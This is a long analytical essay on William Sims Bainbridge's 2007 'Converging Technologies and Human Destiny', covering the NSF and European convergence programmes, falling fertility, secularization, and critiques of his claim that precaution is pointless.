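# William Sims Bainbridge's "Converging Technologies and Human Destiny" (2007)

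## The essay and the debate over converging technologies

"Converging Technologies and Human Destiny" is a 2007 essay by the American sociologist William Sims Bainbridge in the *Journal of Medicine and Philosophy*. Bainbridge holds that Western civilization has begun to collapse, with people having too few children, families breaking down and religions losing influence. He concludes that it is therefore "pointless to be cautious" about new technology. He wants science to provide a new basis for ethics and for a new civilization that should eventually spread to other stars.

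Shores (2009), in *Bainbridge, Converging Technologies and Human Destiny*, goes through the first half of the essay section by section. Bainbridge opens with a short call to speed up technology, then discusses falling birth rates, family and ageing, and the decline of religion. Although his introduction promises that humanity can transform its own nature, he describes this emergency before presenting the remaking of human beings as the way out of it.

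Bainbridge's case for enhancement starts from an odd place, a society that is failing to replace itself. In bioethics, enhancement usually means using technology to raise human abilities above their normal level, as opposed to treating illness, and its defenders often start with what a person stands to gain, such as a better memory or a longer life. Bainbridge's starting point also explains his impatience with precaution, the policy of slowing or limiting a technology until people understand its dangers better. Waiting makes sense for a society that expects to survive long enough to learn what the dangers are, and Bainbridge doubts that the West will.

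### The American programme

The technologies in the title are nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. NBIC convergence, named for their initials, is the expected merging of the four into one body of knowledge and technique. By 2007 Bainbridge had been promoting the idea for six years while working for the US government.

Bainbridge and Mihail Roco were key organizers of a planning meeting on 11 May 2001 at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of American basic research. Roco was an engineer who led nanotechnology initiatives there. The workshop followed in December, jointly sponsored by the NSF and the Department of Commerce. The speakers included Newt Gingrich, the former Speaker of the House of Representatives, and Philip Bond, an Undersecretary of Commerce. Senior managers from IBM, Hewlett Packard and Lucent attended,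 and NASA and the Department of Energy also took part. The workshop had about 50 presentations, on subjects as varied as delayed ageing and homeland security.

Roco and Bainbridge edited the proceedings, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002). Their overview lists 20 things that convergence could deliver, many of them within 10 to 20 years. Fast interfaces would connect the human brain directly to machines, for use in factories, cars and war. The body would become more durable, easier to repair, and more resistant to stress, biological threats and ageing. The list also includes new principles of management. The editors thought that pursuing many of these paths at once could bring "a golden age", and that the century could end in world peace and universal prosperity, with humanity perhaps linked up like a single brain.

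Some contributors went further than the editors. One proposed a "Giant UpLoad Process", a sixth sense that would let a person take in a whole book at once and have its contents ready for use. Warren Robinett imagined running a human mind on computer hardware, in a piece that Bainbridge cites in the 2007 essay. Roco and Bainbridge printed these ideas alongside fairly ordinary medical and agricultural proposals without trying to separate the likely from the unlikely.

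The technologies were supposed to converge mainly through nanotechnology, the control of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. In *Knowledge politics and new converging technologies* (2009), the sociologist Steve Fuller describes the American strategy as one of leverage. Engineers first make modest practical gains at the nanoscale, such as clearing arteries or repairing nerves. The value of these gains lies in the research they open up, first in biotechnology and computing and then, most ambitiously, in cognitive science. Fuller also finds that the ambition is older than the term "converging technologies". He quotes a 1934 policy statement in which Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation asked whether scientists could learn enough about vital processes to "rationalize human behaviour". That statement laid the basis for funding what became molecular biology, which succeeded as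 a science but has not yet rationalized human behaviour.

The American organizers used "enhancement" broadly enough to cover their whole programme. George Khushf points out in *Open Questions in the Ethics of Convergence* (2007) that they counted brain-machine interfaces and genetic enhancements, as bioethicists would, but also software for better teamwork, nanotechnology for cleaning up the environment and conventional medicine. Bioethicists contrast enhancement with therapy, whereas the organizers seem to have contrasted it with "diminishment", which nobody favours. This broad meaning makes enhancement easy to agree to, but agreeing to better teamwork software does nothing to justify brain-machine interfaces.

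The 2002 report also had hostile readers at home. In *Carried Away with Convergence* (summer 2003), the editors of The New Atlantis mocked its "breathless futurism" and complained that the contributors paid only lip service to ethics. They also noted that early versions of the report warned that recent economic, political and violent turmoil showed the world system to be unstable, so that "we may not have the luxury of delay", and that catastrophe might follow if people failed to choose a direction boldly. Later versions omit this passage, which the editors thought juvenile and wisely removed. The programme's own papers had therefore presented delay as the dangerous option years before Bainbridge tied that claim to birth rates.

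### The European answer

The European Commission set up its own 25-member expert group in December 2003, chaired by Kristine Bruland, with the philosopher Alfred Nordmann as rapporteur, the member who drafts the text. The group delivered its report in July 2004. In *Converging Technologies*, Nordmann (2004) describes technologies as converging when they help one another towards a common goal. For instance, nanotechnology gives biologists new probes and sensors, biology offers engineers the mechanisms cells use to recognize and transport things, and computing lets both groups model what they are doing.

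That definition requires convergence to have a goal, so somebody has to choose one. "Improving human performance" is one possibility, "battlefield domination" is another, and a Norwegian researcher suggested salmon-productive aquatic environments. The group declined to recommend any single goal and emphasized how societies choose. Its sample projects were language processing, the treatment of obesity, and buildings that generate energy and recycle waste. It also wanted social scientists and philosophers involved from the start, under the label "Converging Technologies for the European Knowledge Society".

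In discussing enhancement, the group distinguished engineering *of* the mind and body, which alters the person, for example with electronic implants, from engineering *for* the mind and body, which alters tools and surroundings. Examples of the second kind include devices that let people monitor their own health or get information more easily. The group wanted research to concentrate on this second kind. It admitted that such engineering can still affect the mind, since video games can change how people think without anyone directly altering their neurons. It also admitted that with either kind, people might hand over more and more of their freedom and responsibility to machines.

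A short science-fiction passage in the report shows why the group doubted that brain implants would be widely adopted. In it, implants reach the market and demand is high. Two years later, 5 percent of the implants appear never to have worked, another 5 percent of users have lost access within three months, and a small percentage have suffered irreversible brain damage or gone mad. Meanwhile, a voice-controlled wristband that has been on sale for several years provides all the same services, and the implants flop. The passage challenges an assumption hidden on both sides of the enhancement debate, that everyone will want a device inside their head if it gives them an advantage.

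The group's two showcase projects are less convincing today, or at least they fit its own distinction badly. For the American approach, it picked the Institute for Soldier Nanotechnologies at MIT, an Army-funded centre founded in March 2002. There, 44 professors were working towards a 21st-century battle suit that would add muscular strength, protect against bullets and support the body's exchange with its environment. For the European approach, it picked the Artificial Hand Project at Lund University in Sweden. Researchers there aimed to pick up a patient's signals through muscle electrodes or microchips in the nervous system, and to send information about surface textures back to the brain. In the first experiments, patients had learned to control a virtual hand.

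By that test, the hand is the clearer case of engineering of the body, because it involves a chip in the central nervous system, while a soldier can take the suit off. The hand seems more acceptable because it makes up for a loss. This is the old distinction between therapy and enhancement, and the group falls back on it when it discusses the hand as a costly, highly customized service within public health care.

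Khushf complains instead that the European group chose its examples to make the Americans look militaristic and crudely commercial. He notes that much of the American military research has medical uses, and that European researchers he had talked to often had radical visions of enhancement themselves. He is probably right about the choice of examples, but the military side did come from the Americans, who had given national security a whole section of the 2002 report.

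Bainbridge wrote the 2007 essay partly against the precautionary stance he saw in this document. The group wanted monitoring and constraints where researchers set out to produce materials with truly unpredictable properties, and a strict line between military ambitions and European research. It also said that future debate might rule out funding for research that treats natural ageing as a disease to be cured, which would run directly against Bainbridge's hopes. But the same group called for "swift and bold action" to make converging technologies a research priority, and it expected European investment to bring benefits in health, education and energy. Because the group proposed funding research under supervision, even a good argument that a halt would be ruinous does not refute most of its plan.

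Public discussion of the report began at a conference in Brussels on 14 and 15 September 2004, which Coenen, Rader and Fleischer describe in *Of Visions, Dreams and Nightmares*. The members spoke for themselves, not for the Commission. But according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* of a later EU-funded project on convergence, people came to see their concept as the official European approach, while several Commission officials were pursuing ideas largely unconnected to it. The concept had less influence outside Europe. Fuller searched the scholarly literature for the phrase "converging technologies" and found that before 2002 it was used mainly in business information systems and teaching methods. After 2002 it mostly referred to the NSF's project. The European responses had much less effect, and authors usually cited them as criticism of the American original. Fuller judged that the Americans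 were winning "at least at the level of ideology", so by his account Bainbridge was attacking European caution from the stronger side.

### Bainbridge in 2007

Bainbridge came to nanotechnology late in his career. He took his doctorate in sociology at Harvard in 1975, and his first book, *The Spaceflight Revolution* (1976), was about the movement behind space exploration. For his second, *Satan's Power* (1978), he spent several years inside the Process Church, a small religious group founded by former Scientologists. In the 1980s he and the sociologist Rodney Stark wrote *The Future of Religion* and *A Theory of Religion*, which explain religious involvement through the rewards people want and the promises they accept when they cannot get those rewards. He joined the NSF in 1992 to direct its sociology programme, and by the time of the essay he was deputy director of its Division of Information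 and Intelligent Systems.

The essay covers birth rates, creeds and starships because Bainbridge was bringing together 30 years of his own research. Its reference list includes 23 works he wrote alone, as well as United Nations population projections, a CIA report on demographic trends, several studies of 19th-century communes, and two works of fiction by Robert Heinlein. Readers can expect the essay to rely more on the sociology of religion than on engineering.

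Bainbridge notes that the views in the essay do not necessarily represent those of the NSF. The disclaimer is standard, but it is relevant here because the 2002 report came out of a workshop with two federal sponsors, while the claim that Western civilization is beginning to collapse, and the conclusions about ethics that follow, are his own.

### The special issue

The essay appeared in volume 32, issue 3 of the journal, a special issue on convergence that Khushf put together. It follows Khushf's introduction. Nordmann then argues for "productive disillusionment" about convergence, and the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy warns about the wish to escape the human condition. Andy Clark, a philosopher of cognitive science, attacks the European distinction between engineering "of" and "for" on other grounds. He argues that human minds and bodies have always absorbed their tools, as a blind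 person absorbs a walking stick, so there is no fixed human hardware for the distinction to protect. Jeroen van den Hoven and Pieter Vermaas write on privacy when goods carry tiny radio tags. Khushf closes the issue with ten open questions.

Bainbridge's essay on the fall of the West is an unusual fit for a journal of medical philosophy, and Khushf's closing piece explains why it appeared there. He recalls that scientists and theologians fought openly in the 1960s and early 1970s over what genetics would do to human nature. Later bioethicists broke that dispute into small, precise questions, such as whether people can keep genetic information private. In 1991 Eric Juengst edited an influential issue of the same journal that championed this approach. Khushf thought bioethicists had since forgotten how to ask large questions, and he set out to do the opposite of what Juengst had done. Bainbridge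 suited that purpose very well, Nordmann less so. Khushf calls Nordmann's words "the most dangerous" in the issue because they are "too reasonable".

The contributors already knew one another's projects. Nordmann had drafted the European report, and Dupuy had sat on the group. Khushf had written a chapter for a volume on convergence that Bainbridge and Roco edited, and NSF grants supported his pieces in the issue. Khushf observes that neither the American nor the European working group included a representative of any religious tradition. Believers therefore had no representation in the debate to which Bainbridge contributed his claim that their faith was finished.

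## Why Bainbridge thought caution was pointless

Bainbridge's case against caution comes down to five steps, though he does not number them himself.

1. Fertility in the advanced nations has fallen below replacement, the number of children per woman (about 2.1 where few people die young) that keeps a population the same size in the long run. The family is also dissolving.
2. Science undermines the religious faith that sustained both births and morals, while the people who keep their faith have more children than the people who lose it.
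3. Ethics that rests on that faith is losing its basis.
4. Only two futures remain: a world of rival fundamentalisms, or a transcendence of the human condition through unified science.
5. So precaution is pointless.

Bainbridge describes the two futures on page 198, in a passage that Khushf quotes. In the first, Christendom holds the Americas, Islam spreads further into Africa and Europe, and "a swarm of unimaginable new cults" conquers Asia. Faith stops scientific progress, and ruling elites keep technology for their own purposes. In the second, the sciences and technologies unite and produce "a dynamic new creed to replace religion". People go into space and change their own nature. On this view, if the West slows its research, the first future happens by default.

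### The birth rates

Bainbridge put the world's population at 6.1 billion, growing by 1.2 percent a year, with half of the increase in India, China, Pakistan, Nigeria, Bangladesh and Indonesia. But many European populations had levelled off or begun to shrink, and he thought the real danger was extinction, not overpopulation. He also expected ageing societies to run out of money to support their old people. As Shores recounts, he conceded that longer lives had come mostly from sanitation and health education, and that exercising, eating less fat and not smoking would do more for people than advanced medicine, which is awkward in an essay calling for faster biotechnology.

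The alarm comes from simple arithmetic. Suppose women everywhere have 1.4 children on average. That is two thirds of the replacement rate of 2.1, so each generation is two thirds the size of the last, and after *n* generations 8 billion people become 8 billion × (2/3)ⁿ. At 30 years per generation, about 139 million people would remain after 300 years and about 11,000 after 1,000 years.

In *Demographic collapse*, Bainbridge (2009) wrote that humanity could die out within a thousand years just by having too few children. For 8 billion people to dwindle to one in that time, the whole world would need a constant rate of about 1.06 children per woman. South Korea is already below that, but no large region is known to have stayed that low for even a century. Bainbridge noted that every country in the European Union had too few births to sustain its population, and he thought cultural globalization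 could spread the pattern to the rest of the world. He considered moderate and radical social remedies, found them unsatisfactory, and concluded that perhaps humans could survive only by evolving into something no longer human. The 2007 essay had already raised the danger of extinction alongside the collapse of the West, while the 2009 paper is about the species as a whole.

The later paper also weakens the claim about families. Bainbridge treated the United States as an exception, where immigrants and unwed mothers kept fertility high. By his own account, then, some of the family change he counted as decay was helping to keep the birth rate up. The United States is no longer an exception, since its fertility had fallen to 1.66 children per woman by 2020.

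Forecasters have moved much closer to Bainbridge's view. In *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), the United Nations put the chance that world population will peak this century at 80 percent, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier. The UN's central projection, summarized in IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*, is a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and a decline to 10.2 billion by 2100. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick project an earlier, lower peak of about 9 billion around 2056, according to Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. In a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), they estimate that global fertility probably fell below the replacement rate for the first time in 2026.

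Population projections vary widely beyond 2100. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) presents projections to 2300 by the demographer Samir KC. If fertility settles at 1.75, the world has about 4.2 billion people in 2300. Other scenarios give anything from 1 billion to more than 15 billion. The simple calculation gives a much lower figure, 139 million, because it assumes a fertility rate of 1.4 worldwide from the start and ignores the large generations of young people who have yet to have children.

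The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears give the most careful version of Bainbridge's worry in *With a Whimper* (2023), which extends the UN projection by assuming that every country eventually converges on the 2020 American fertility rate of 1.66 children per woman. Under that assumption, annual births fall from around 140 million to under 10 million by 2445, and four fifths of all the humans who will ever live have already been born. Geruso and Spears worry that a much smaller population might not survive some other disaster, not that low birth rates alone will reduce it to zero.

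Birth rates could recover, but there is no reason in the recent record to expect it soon. Geruso and Spears looked at women born since 1950 in countries with reliable records and found 27 countries where lifetime fertility had fallen below 1.9. In none of them has it risen above 2 again. This doesn't rule out a recovery, because the mothers of the baby boom were born before 1950 and so aren't included. Prospect's *Too few people?* recalls that experts widely expected Western depopulation in the decades before the Second World War, and then the baby boom came.

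Spears and Geruso made the case to a general audience in *After the Spike* (2025). They want the population to stabilize without coercion, and they admit that nobody knows how to do it. Catholic World Report's review, *After the Spike ranges from frustrating and flawed to commendable and valuable*, notes that child benefits, tax credits, paid leave and free IVF have had little effect. Bainbridge was right that ordinary social policy looked weak. But Spears and Geruso start from much the same numbers and call for research into why people have fewer children, which has little to do with remaking human beings.

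The projected extinction dates are less reliable than the direction of the trend. Swanson and Tayman (2025) calculate that humans could be extinct by 2394 if the current decline in birth rates continues, which is a much stronger assumption than low but steady fertility.

The demographic half of Bainbridge's first premise has held up, but the decline in fertility is no longer particularly Western. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find it concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women. They suggest that modern life makes a third child expensive and makes it easier to have none. If fertility is falling in Latin America and among both Muslims and non-Muslims in India, the loss of Christian faith in Europe cannot be the whole explanation.

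### What faith was for

Bainbridge's account of religion comes from his work with Rodney Stark. People bargain with one another for the rewards they want, but some rewards are scarce, and nobody on earth can supply eternal life. In place of such rewards, people accept what Stark and Bainbridge call compensators, which are promises of a future or supernatural reward. A small compensator might be a charm against an illness. The largest are promises of a meaning for life or victory over death, which only a supernatural power could provide. Churches can therefore offer compensators that political parties can't. It also helps churches that nobody can check whether the dead receive what they were promised.

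On this theory, religion cannot disappear. When an established church becomes worldly and stops making strong promises, sects revive the old promises and new cults invent others. Secularization, the decline of religious belief and of religion's hold on public institutions, therefore limits itself. Bainbridge later revised that conclusion in *Across the Secular Abyss*, published in the same year as the essay. He argued there that science and technology could now provide enough of what religion had promised, eventually including immortality, to make religion disappear.

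The old theory allowed for this change. Bainbridge restated it in a 2009 article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, writing that religion will arise in any intelligent species that has a society and strong desires "which the current level of technology cannot satisfy". On this theory, the need for religion goes away once technology advances far enough. He also cited cognitive scientists who think evolution wired religion into the brain, so that people could not give it up without a major change in human nature. Bainbridge took this as another reason to change human nature, where most writers would take it as a reason to expect religion to last.

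The 2007 essay applies the theory to birth rates. In a passage that Khushf quotes, Bainbridge describes the old world of faith as one that "compensated wretched but fertile people for the misery of their lives". He thinks that without the promise, people lose both the comfort and the fertility.

The revised theory doesn't explain why hundreds of millions of people have left religion while still expecting to die. Something other than technological immortality must have led them to leave. Bainbridge could answer that medicine, pensions and safer lives have removed much of the misery for which people once needed compensators. That is plausible, but then people can become secular without any of the technologies he wants to speed up. Technological immortality is also a compensator by his own definition until somebody achieves it.

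He also attacks religious belief more directly by arguing that brain science explains mental life without a soul. This is a problem for people who think of the soul as a separate thing that does the thinking, but less so for the many Christian theologians who have abandoned that view and hope instead for God's resurrection of the whole person.

Bainbridge's argument from cosmology has two parts. First, everything in the universe may add up to zero because the positives and negatives cancel out, in which case creating it took no work and needed no creator. Second, if the cosmos varies without limit, order and intelligence will arise somewhere by chance, and observers will exist only in such places. Both ideas resemble serious proposals in physics, and Bainbridge cites articles on inflation and string theory. But a total of zero does not explain why there are physical laws that allow things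 to cancel out, and a believer may think God is responsible for those laws. At most, the physics weakens one traditional argument for God.

Bainbridge does not expect the devout to be persuaded in any case, because he thinks they are too incurious to learn the science. So science changes the minds of people who already have few children but not of those with large families, which is why he fears a religious takeover.

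### Whether the devout take over

In a hypothetical population of 100, five people are devout, and all children keep their parents' faith. The devout group grows by half each generation, which takes about 3.15 children per woman, while the rest of the population shrinks by a third.

| Generation | Devout | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.0 | 95.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 63.3 | 70.8 |
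| 2 | 11.3 | 42.2 | 53.5 |
| 3 | 16.9 | 28.1 | 45.0 |
| 4 | 25.3 | 18.8 | 44.1 |
| 5 | 38.0 | 12.5 | 50.5 |

The devout are the majority by the fourth generation, about 120 years on, and the total population then starts to rise. Humanity doesn't go extinct in this case, which matters because Bainbridge warns of both extinction and a devout majority. Humanity can die out only if the devout stop multiplying too, so evidence for one of these predictions is evidence against the other.

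The example's weakness is its assumption that all the children stay. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, worked out what happens when some leave. Let *F* be the number of daughters per woman in the high-fertility group and *p* the share of children who keep its ways. If nobody joins from outside, the group shrinks whenever *p* × *F* is less than 1. In the example *F* is 1.5, so the devout decline along with everyone else if they keep fewer than two thirds of their children.

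Even with some converts, a high-fertility group may not be enough to keep the population from shrinking. Arenberg and colleagues give a case in which the population still shrinks when high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters each and keep 80 percent of them in the group, while other women have 0.33 daughters each and a quarter of those daughters switch to the high-fertility group.

In practice, religious groups often fail to keep many of their children. The Wild Hunt's *Conversion and Modern Spiritual Seeking* cites Pew survey data showing that about 56 percent of American adults still identify with their childhood religion. That figure covers all adults, not just those raised in strictly devout groups, but a group that kept only 56 percent of its children would need about 3.75 children per woman to maintain its numbers. Arenberg and colleagues report that the share of Americans who call themselves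 religious fell from 57 percent in 1988 to 43 percent in 2019. Religious women still have more children than nonreligious women, but lifetime fertility fell by about 20 percent in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s.

The pattern is similar worldwide. According to Pew Research Center (2025), the number of people with no religion grew by 17 percent between 2010 and 2020, while the number with a religion grew by 11 percent. Christians have relatively many children, but Pew finds that so many adults leave Christianity that it is shrinking as a share of the world's population.

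Some small groups do fit Bainbridge's fear. According to *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, the Amish grew from about 5,000 members in 1920 to about 280,000 in 2013, with more than six children per family and despite many defections. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, argue more generally that children inherit a tendency to have large families, so populations will grow again. Arenberg and colleagues object that their model leaves out changes in how many children people want, and those changes have cut family size drastically within a few generations.

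A takeover by a group like the Amish is possible but would be slow. Geruso and Spears cite simulations in which a very fertile minority takes about seven centuries to have a major effect on world population. Such a takeover would also look very different from Bainbridge's first future, in which enormous religious blocs divide the continents. With so many Christians leaving the faith, a solidly Christian bloc in the Americas looks unlikely. Islam fits his picture better, since Pew Research Center found it to be the fastest-growing major religion between 2010 and 2020.

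### Are there only two futures?

Japan and Israel are hard to place in Bainbridge's scheme. Japan's fertility has been below replacement for about 50 years. Its population has aged and it has bought many machines, but fundamentalists have not taken over and its people have not transcended the human condition. Israel is technologically advanced but has 2.75 children per woman, partly because of its ultra-Orthodox families.

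An ageing society may even innovate more. In *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026) find more labour-saving patents and more high-tech activity in countries and regions with lower birth rates. They argue that firms develop such technology because young workers are scarce. According to a summary from MIT, falling birth rates have not slowed economic growth over the past 70 years. But the world's population was still growing during those decades, and Geruso and Spears fear that a shrinking world might run short of inventors.

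Bainbridge's best reply is that all these cases are temporary. A population that stays below replacement keeps shrinking until people have more children or nobody is left. That arithmetic is right. The economist Robin Hanson reaches a similar conclusion in *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It* on his blog, Overcoming Bias, where he expects a decline and a pause in innovation lasting several centuries, until insular groups such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews repopulate the world. But births could recover in many other ways. Hanson has also discussed new subcultures that would keep most modern values while being fertile and insular enough to last. Secular people might come to want larger families for reasons nobody has thought of yet. Bainbridge shows that the present pattern can't go on forever, but he then picks only two of the things that might replace it.

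### Does an emergency make caution pointless?

Suppose the West is in danger. Let *c* be the chance that it collapses if it proceeds carefully, *r* the chance that rushing saves it when it would otherwise have collapsed, and *d* the chance that rushing causes a separate disaster. The West then survives with probability 1 − *c* if it is careful and (1 − *d*)(1 − *c* + *cr*) if it rushes.

If collapse is certain, *c* is 1, careful development has no chance, and caution really would be "pointless". Haste is then the better bet however dangerous it is, provided it has some chance of working. But if the chance of collapse is 50 percent and haste would avert a fifth of those collapses, haste is worth it only if its own risk of disaster is below about 17 percent. Even this estimate favors Bainbridge's argument, because it assumes that careful development never produces any useful technology.

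Some serious people think *d* is large. The astronomer Milan Ćirković discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which holds that continued technological development under present conditions will probably devastate civilization. Bainbridge's own reference list includes *Our Final Hour* (2003), in which the astronomer Martin Rees gives civilization no better than even odds of surviving the century, largely because of new technology. A society that is already shrinking has fewer people and less money to recover from an accident, so it has more reason to be careful with dangerous experiments.

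The decline Bainbridge fears is also too slow to justify panic. A birth rate of 1.4 takes a century or more to do that damage, while a laboratory accident could do it in weeks. Spending five or ten years testing a new material or a brain implant would make very little difference to the population of 2300, and it is unclear how most of the converging technologies would raise the birth rate. Precaution can also be selective. The European experts' constraints on unpredictable materials would still allow fertility research.

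A strong answer open to Bainbridge is that the opportunity for research will not last. If believers hostile to science come to power, or if there are soon too few scientists, research that stops today may never restart, and a ten-year delay could become permanent. Geruso and Spears give him some support, writing that humanity may be racing towards technological abundance but that "depopulation could win the race". That would be a good reason to fund research generously and protect it from political attack. It does not justify skipping the safety tests unless the opportunity will end very soon, and even in the table above, where no child ever leaves the faith, the devout need about 120 years.

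### Ethics after religion

The essay's abstract contains the more sweeping claim that historical events are undermining "the entire basis of ethical decision-making". If that were so, the duty to be careful would lose its basis, along with every other duty.

Western ethics does owe a lot to religion. Malik (2014), in *Without a Moral Safety Net*, explains that belief in a God who made humans in his own image helped monotheists base a person's dignity on human nature rather than on membership of a particular community. Malik adds that faith also restricted the idea, because equality meant equality in the eyes of a Christian, Islamic or Jewish God. But astronomy also owes a lot to astrology and no longer depends on it, so where an idea came from does not settle whether there are good reasons for it now.

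People who leave religion do not generally think they have given up morality. When Pew asked religiously unaffiliated Americans why they have no religion, 78 percent said they can be moral without one, the most common answer, according to Particle.news' *Pew Report Details Why Americans Stay, Leave or Join Religions*. People flatter themselves in surveys, so Denmark and Sweden are better evidence that morality does not depend on religion. For generations, few people there have gone to church regularly, and both countries have kept honest governments and generous care for the weak.

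Bainbridge could borrow a reply from the historian Tom Holland (2022), who argues that secular humanists have kept articles of faith. In its 2002 Amsterdam Declaration, the World Humanist Congress proclaimed the worth and dignity of every individual and said that ethics comes from observation, evaluation and revision. Holland answers that accepting all this takes "a leap of faith" more than an exercise of reason. Bainbridge might add, from his own sociology, that people carried out demanding duties such as raising children partly because they expected a reward in heaven, and that habits can outlast the belief behind them only for a time. This is the strongest form of his claim, but it is a forecast about how people will behave, and it leaves open whether they would still have reason to behave well.

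Precaution depends very little on these disputed beliefs. A person can want a new nanomaterial tested before breathing it in without believing in God, or even in human dignity. Bainbridge's argument also depends on some ethics. If the decline of faith had removed every moral reason, it would have removed the reason for saving civilization too, and there would be no reason to hurry unless science could supply new ones, as he believed it could.

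## What Bainbridge wanted to put in place of religion and the old human nature

Bainbridge thought science could supply new reasons for acting well, partly because he expected it to change what people hope for. If technology can give people longer lives or better minds, they will look to it for what they once hoped to get from heaven. His proposals for replacing the old civilization get progressively harder to accept. They start with a creed and new kinds of family, then move on to redesigned instincts, a new idea of what a person is, and settlement among the stars.

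### A creed drawn from four technologies

Bainbridge draws a lesson from each of the four fields. In lines that Khushf quotes from page 202, he writes that nanotechnology teaches that "the world consists of mechanisms, not mysteries". He calls biotechnology "evolution in action". In his view, the cognitive technologies study human beings themselves and will offer them many ways to alter themselves. By Khushf's account, Bainbridge also thinks information technology is bringing human and machine intelligence together. In Shores's summary, the four fields promise to uncover what really produced the cosmos and human beings, whereas religion offers only mythologies.

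That sounds more like a school syllabus than a creed. But Bainbridge argues that once people use technology to transform themselves, it becomes "more salient for our hopes and beliefs than any ancient myth could be". This is plausible as sociology, since people take an interest in whatever cures them. A creed also has to guide how people live, though, and somebody who accepts all four lessons may still not know whether to look after an ageing parent. In the abstract, Bainbridge appeals to technology's "power to do good". People can use the same power to make poisons, so they need some idea of the good before they can use it well, and the four lessons don't include one.

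Bainbridge describes humanity today as crossing an abyss on a tightrope, from the world of faith to "a new land where we no longer have to live by illusions". He adds that Nietzsche warned people not to look down. He hopes that the converging technologies may themselves be the tightrope (p. 209).

Bainbridge has changed Nietzsche's image by making technology the rope. In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, the rope is the human being, stretched between the animal and the *Übermensch*, the higher kind of being that Nietzsche wanted people to aim for. Zarathustra calls it dangerous to look back and dangerous to stop, which suits an argument against caution. But the story also has an actual tightrope walker, who falls to his death when a jester hurries him along and leaps over him. If technology is the rope, people have a strong reason to test it before relying on it.

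### New families and new instincts

Bainbridge wants a society in which "wisdom and procreation are compatible". Educated, secular people now tend to have small families, and he thinks a science-based civilization needs a way of life in which they have more children. He therefore recommends experiments in living. New reproductive technologies make other forms of family possible, and he thinks people may need new forms of government too.

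Bainbridge's reference list includes a book on the Oneida Community and a history of American communes by Oneida's founder, John Humphrey Noyes. Oneida was a 19th-century commune in New York State with about 300 members at its height. Its members practised "complex marriage", in which every man counted as the husband of every woman. For about 20 years they deliberately had few children. From 1869, the community chose which members should become parents, and they had 58 children in about a decade. The members gave up complex marriage in 1879 and soon turned the commune into a company, which became famous for its cutlery. Bainbridge also cites Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, in which lunar colonists have marriages that last for generations by adding new spouses, and set up their own government after a revolt.

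Oneida shows that people will accept very unusual families and that a community can deliberately raise its birth rate. But its members were intensely religious, and Bainbridge wants experiments that work without faith. The Israeli kibbutzim, many of them secular, are a better test. For decades, children on most kibbutzim slept apart from their parents in communal children's houses. The adults believed in the system and had serious reasons for it, but by the 1990s nearly all had brought their children home to sleep.

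Bainbridge's answer to cases like this is to change the instinct. He argues that human instincts "evolved to sustain life and reproductive success" in surroundings very different from today's, so they may be poor guides to new ways of living. Cognitive science could let people redesign their instincts to fit the environments they are also redesigning.

The first half of this is right. People evolved to enjoy sugar when it was scarce, and now it is plentiful. They also evolved a strong desire for sex, which used to produce children whether or not anyone wanted them, but contraception now lets people have sex without having children. Someone redesigning human instincts to increase births would presumably strengthen the desire for children itself.

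The second half has a serious gap. Bainbridge wants instincts to fit the environment, but he also wants to alter the environment. If both can change, endless combinations would fit. Contented slaves would fit a slave society, and a population that felt no attachment to its children would fit the children's houses very well. The designers therefore need some other standard for choosing which combination to build, and the creed was supposed to provide it. The people they design would also have no say, at least if the changes happen before birth.

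Small changes to instinct don't require an all-out programme. Semaglutide, a drug that imitates a gut hormone, already weakens an appetite that evolved when food was scarce. Companies tested it on thousands of people before selling it for weight loss, and anyone who dislikes the effect can stop taking it.

### How changeable people already are

The best support for Bainbridge's belief that human nature can change comes from Andy Clark's essay in the same special issue, which More and Vita-More reprinted in *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013). Clark argues against seeing people as "locked-in agents" whose minds and bodies stay fixed while their tools improve. For example, someone who explores with a stick, as a blind person does, soon feels the ground at its tip and stops noticing the stick pressing on their hand.

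Clark uses evidence from the brain to answer the possible objection that this is just the same old person using a tool skilfully. Some neurons in a macaque's brain respond both to a touch on the hand and to the sight of objects near it. Researchers recorded from these neurons while the monkeys learned to pull in food with a rake. After five minutes, some also responded to objects anywhere along the rake's length, as if it were part of the arm. Merely holding the rake had no such effect. Other researchers studied people whose brain damage made them ignore things within a certain region of space. When these patients reached with a stick, the region they ignored grew to include everything the stick could reach.

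Clark therefore distinguishes using a tool from incorporating it. Someone using a stick works out its length and calculates what it can reach. When the brain incorporates the stick, it adjusts its map of the body, so the person reaches without calculating. The brain can incorporate machines too. Blind people wore a grid of blunt nails on their backs, driven by a camera on the head. At first they felt only a tingling, but after moving about with it for a while, they reported objects looming towards them and ducked when someone threw a ball. Controlling the camera's movements themselves seems to have been essential.

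Clark suspects that the same is true of thinking. In one experiment, people copied a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen. They looked at the model before picking up each block and again afterwards, apparently to check the colour first and then the position. They were using the screen as a memory store. Clark concludes that a notebook or laptop can become part of a person's thinking in a similar way, though he admits that "the story is murkier by far" for minds than for bodies.

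This supports Bainbridge on one point. If people have always absorbed their tools, nobody can object to an implant just because it changes a human nature that was fixed until now. It doesn't follow that people should make every change they can. Clark writes that "not all change is for the better" and calls the merging of people and machines neutral. He wants a long public debate about how to tell real enhancement from "pernicious encroachment". His evidence also has no bearing on whether science should replace religion, since religious people's brains incorporate tools as well as anyone else's.

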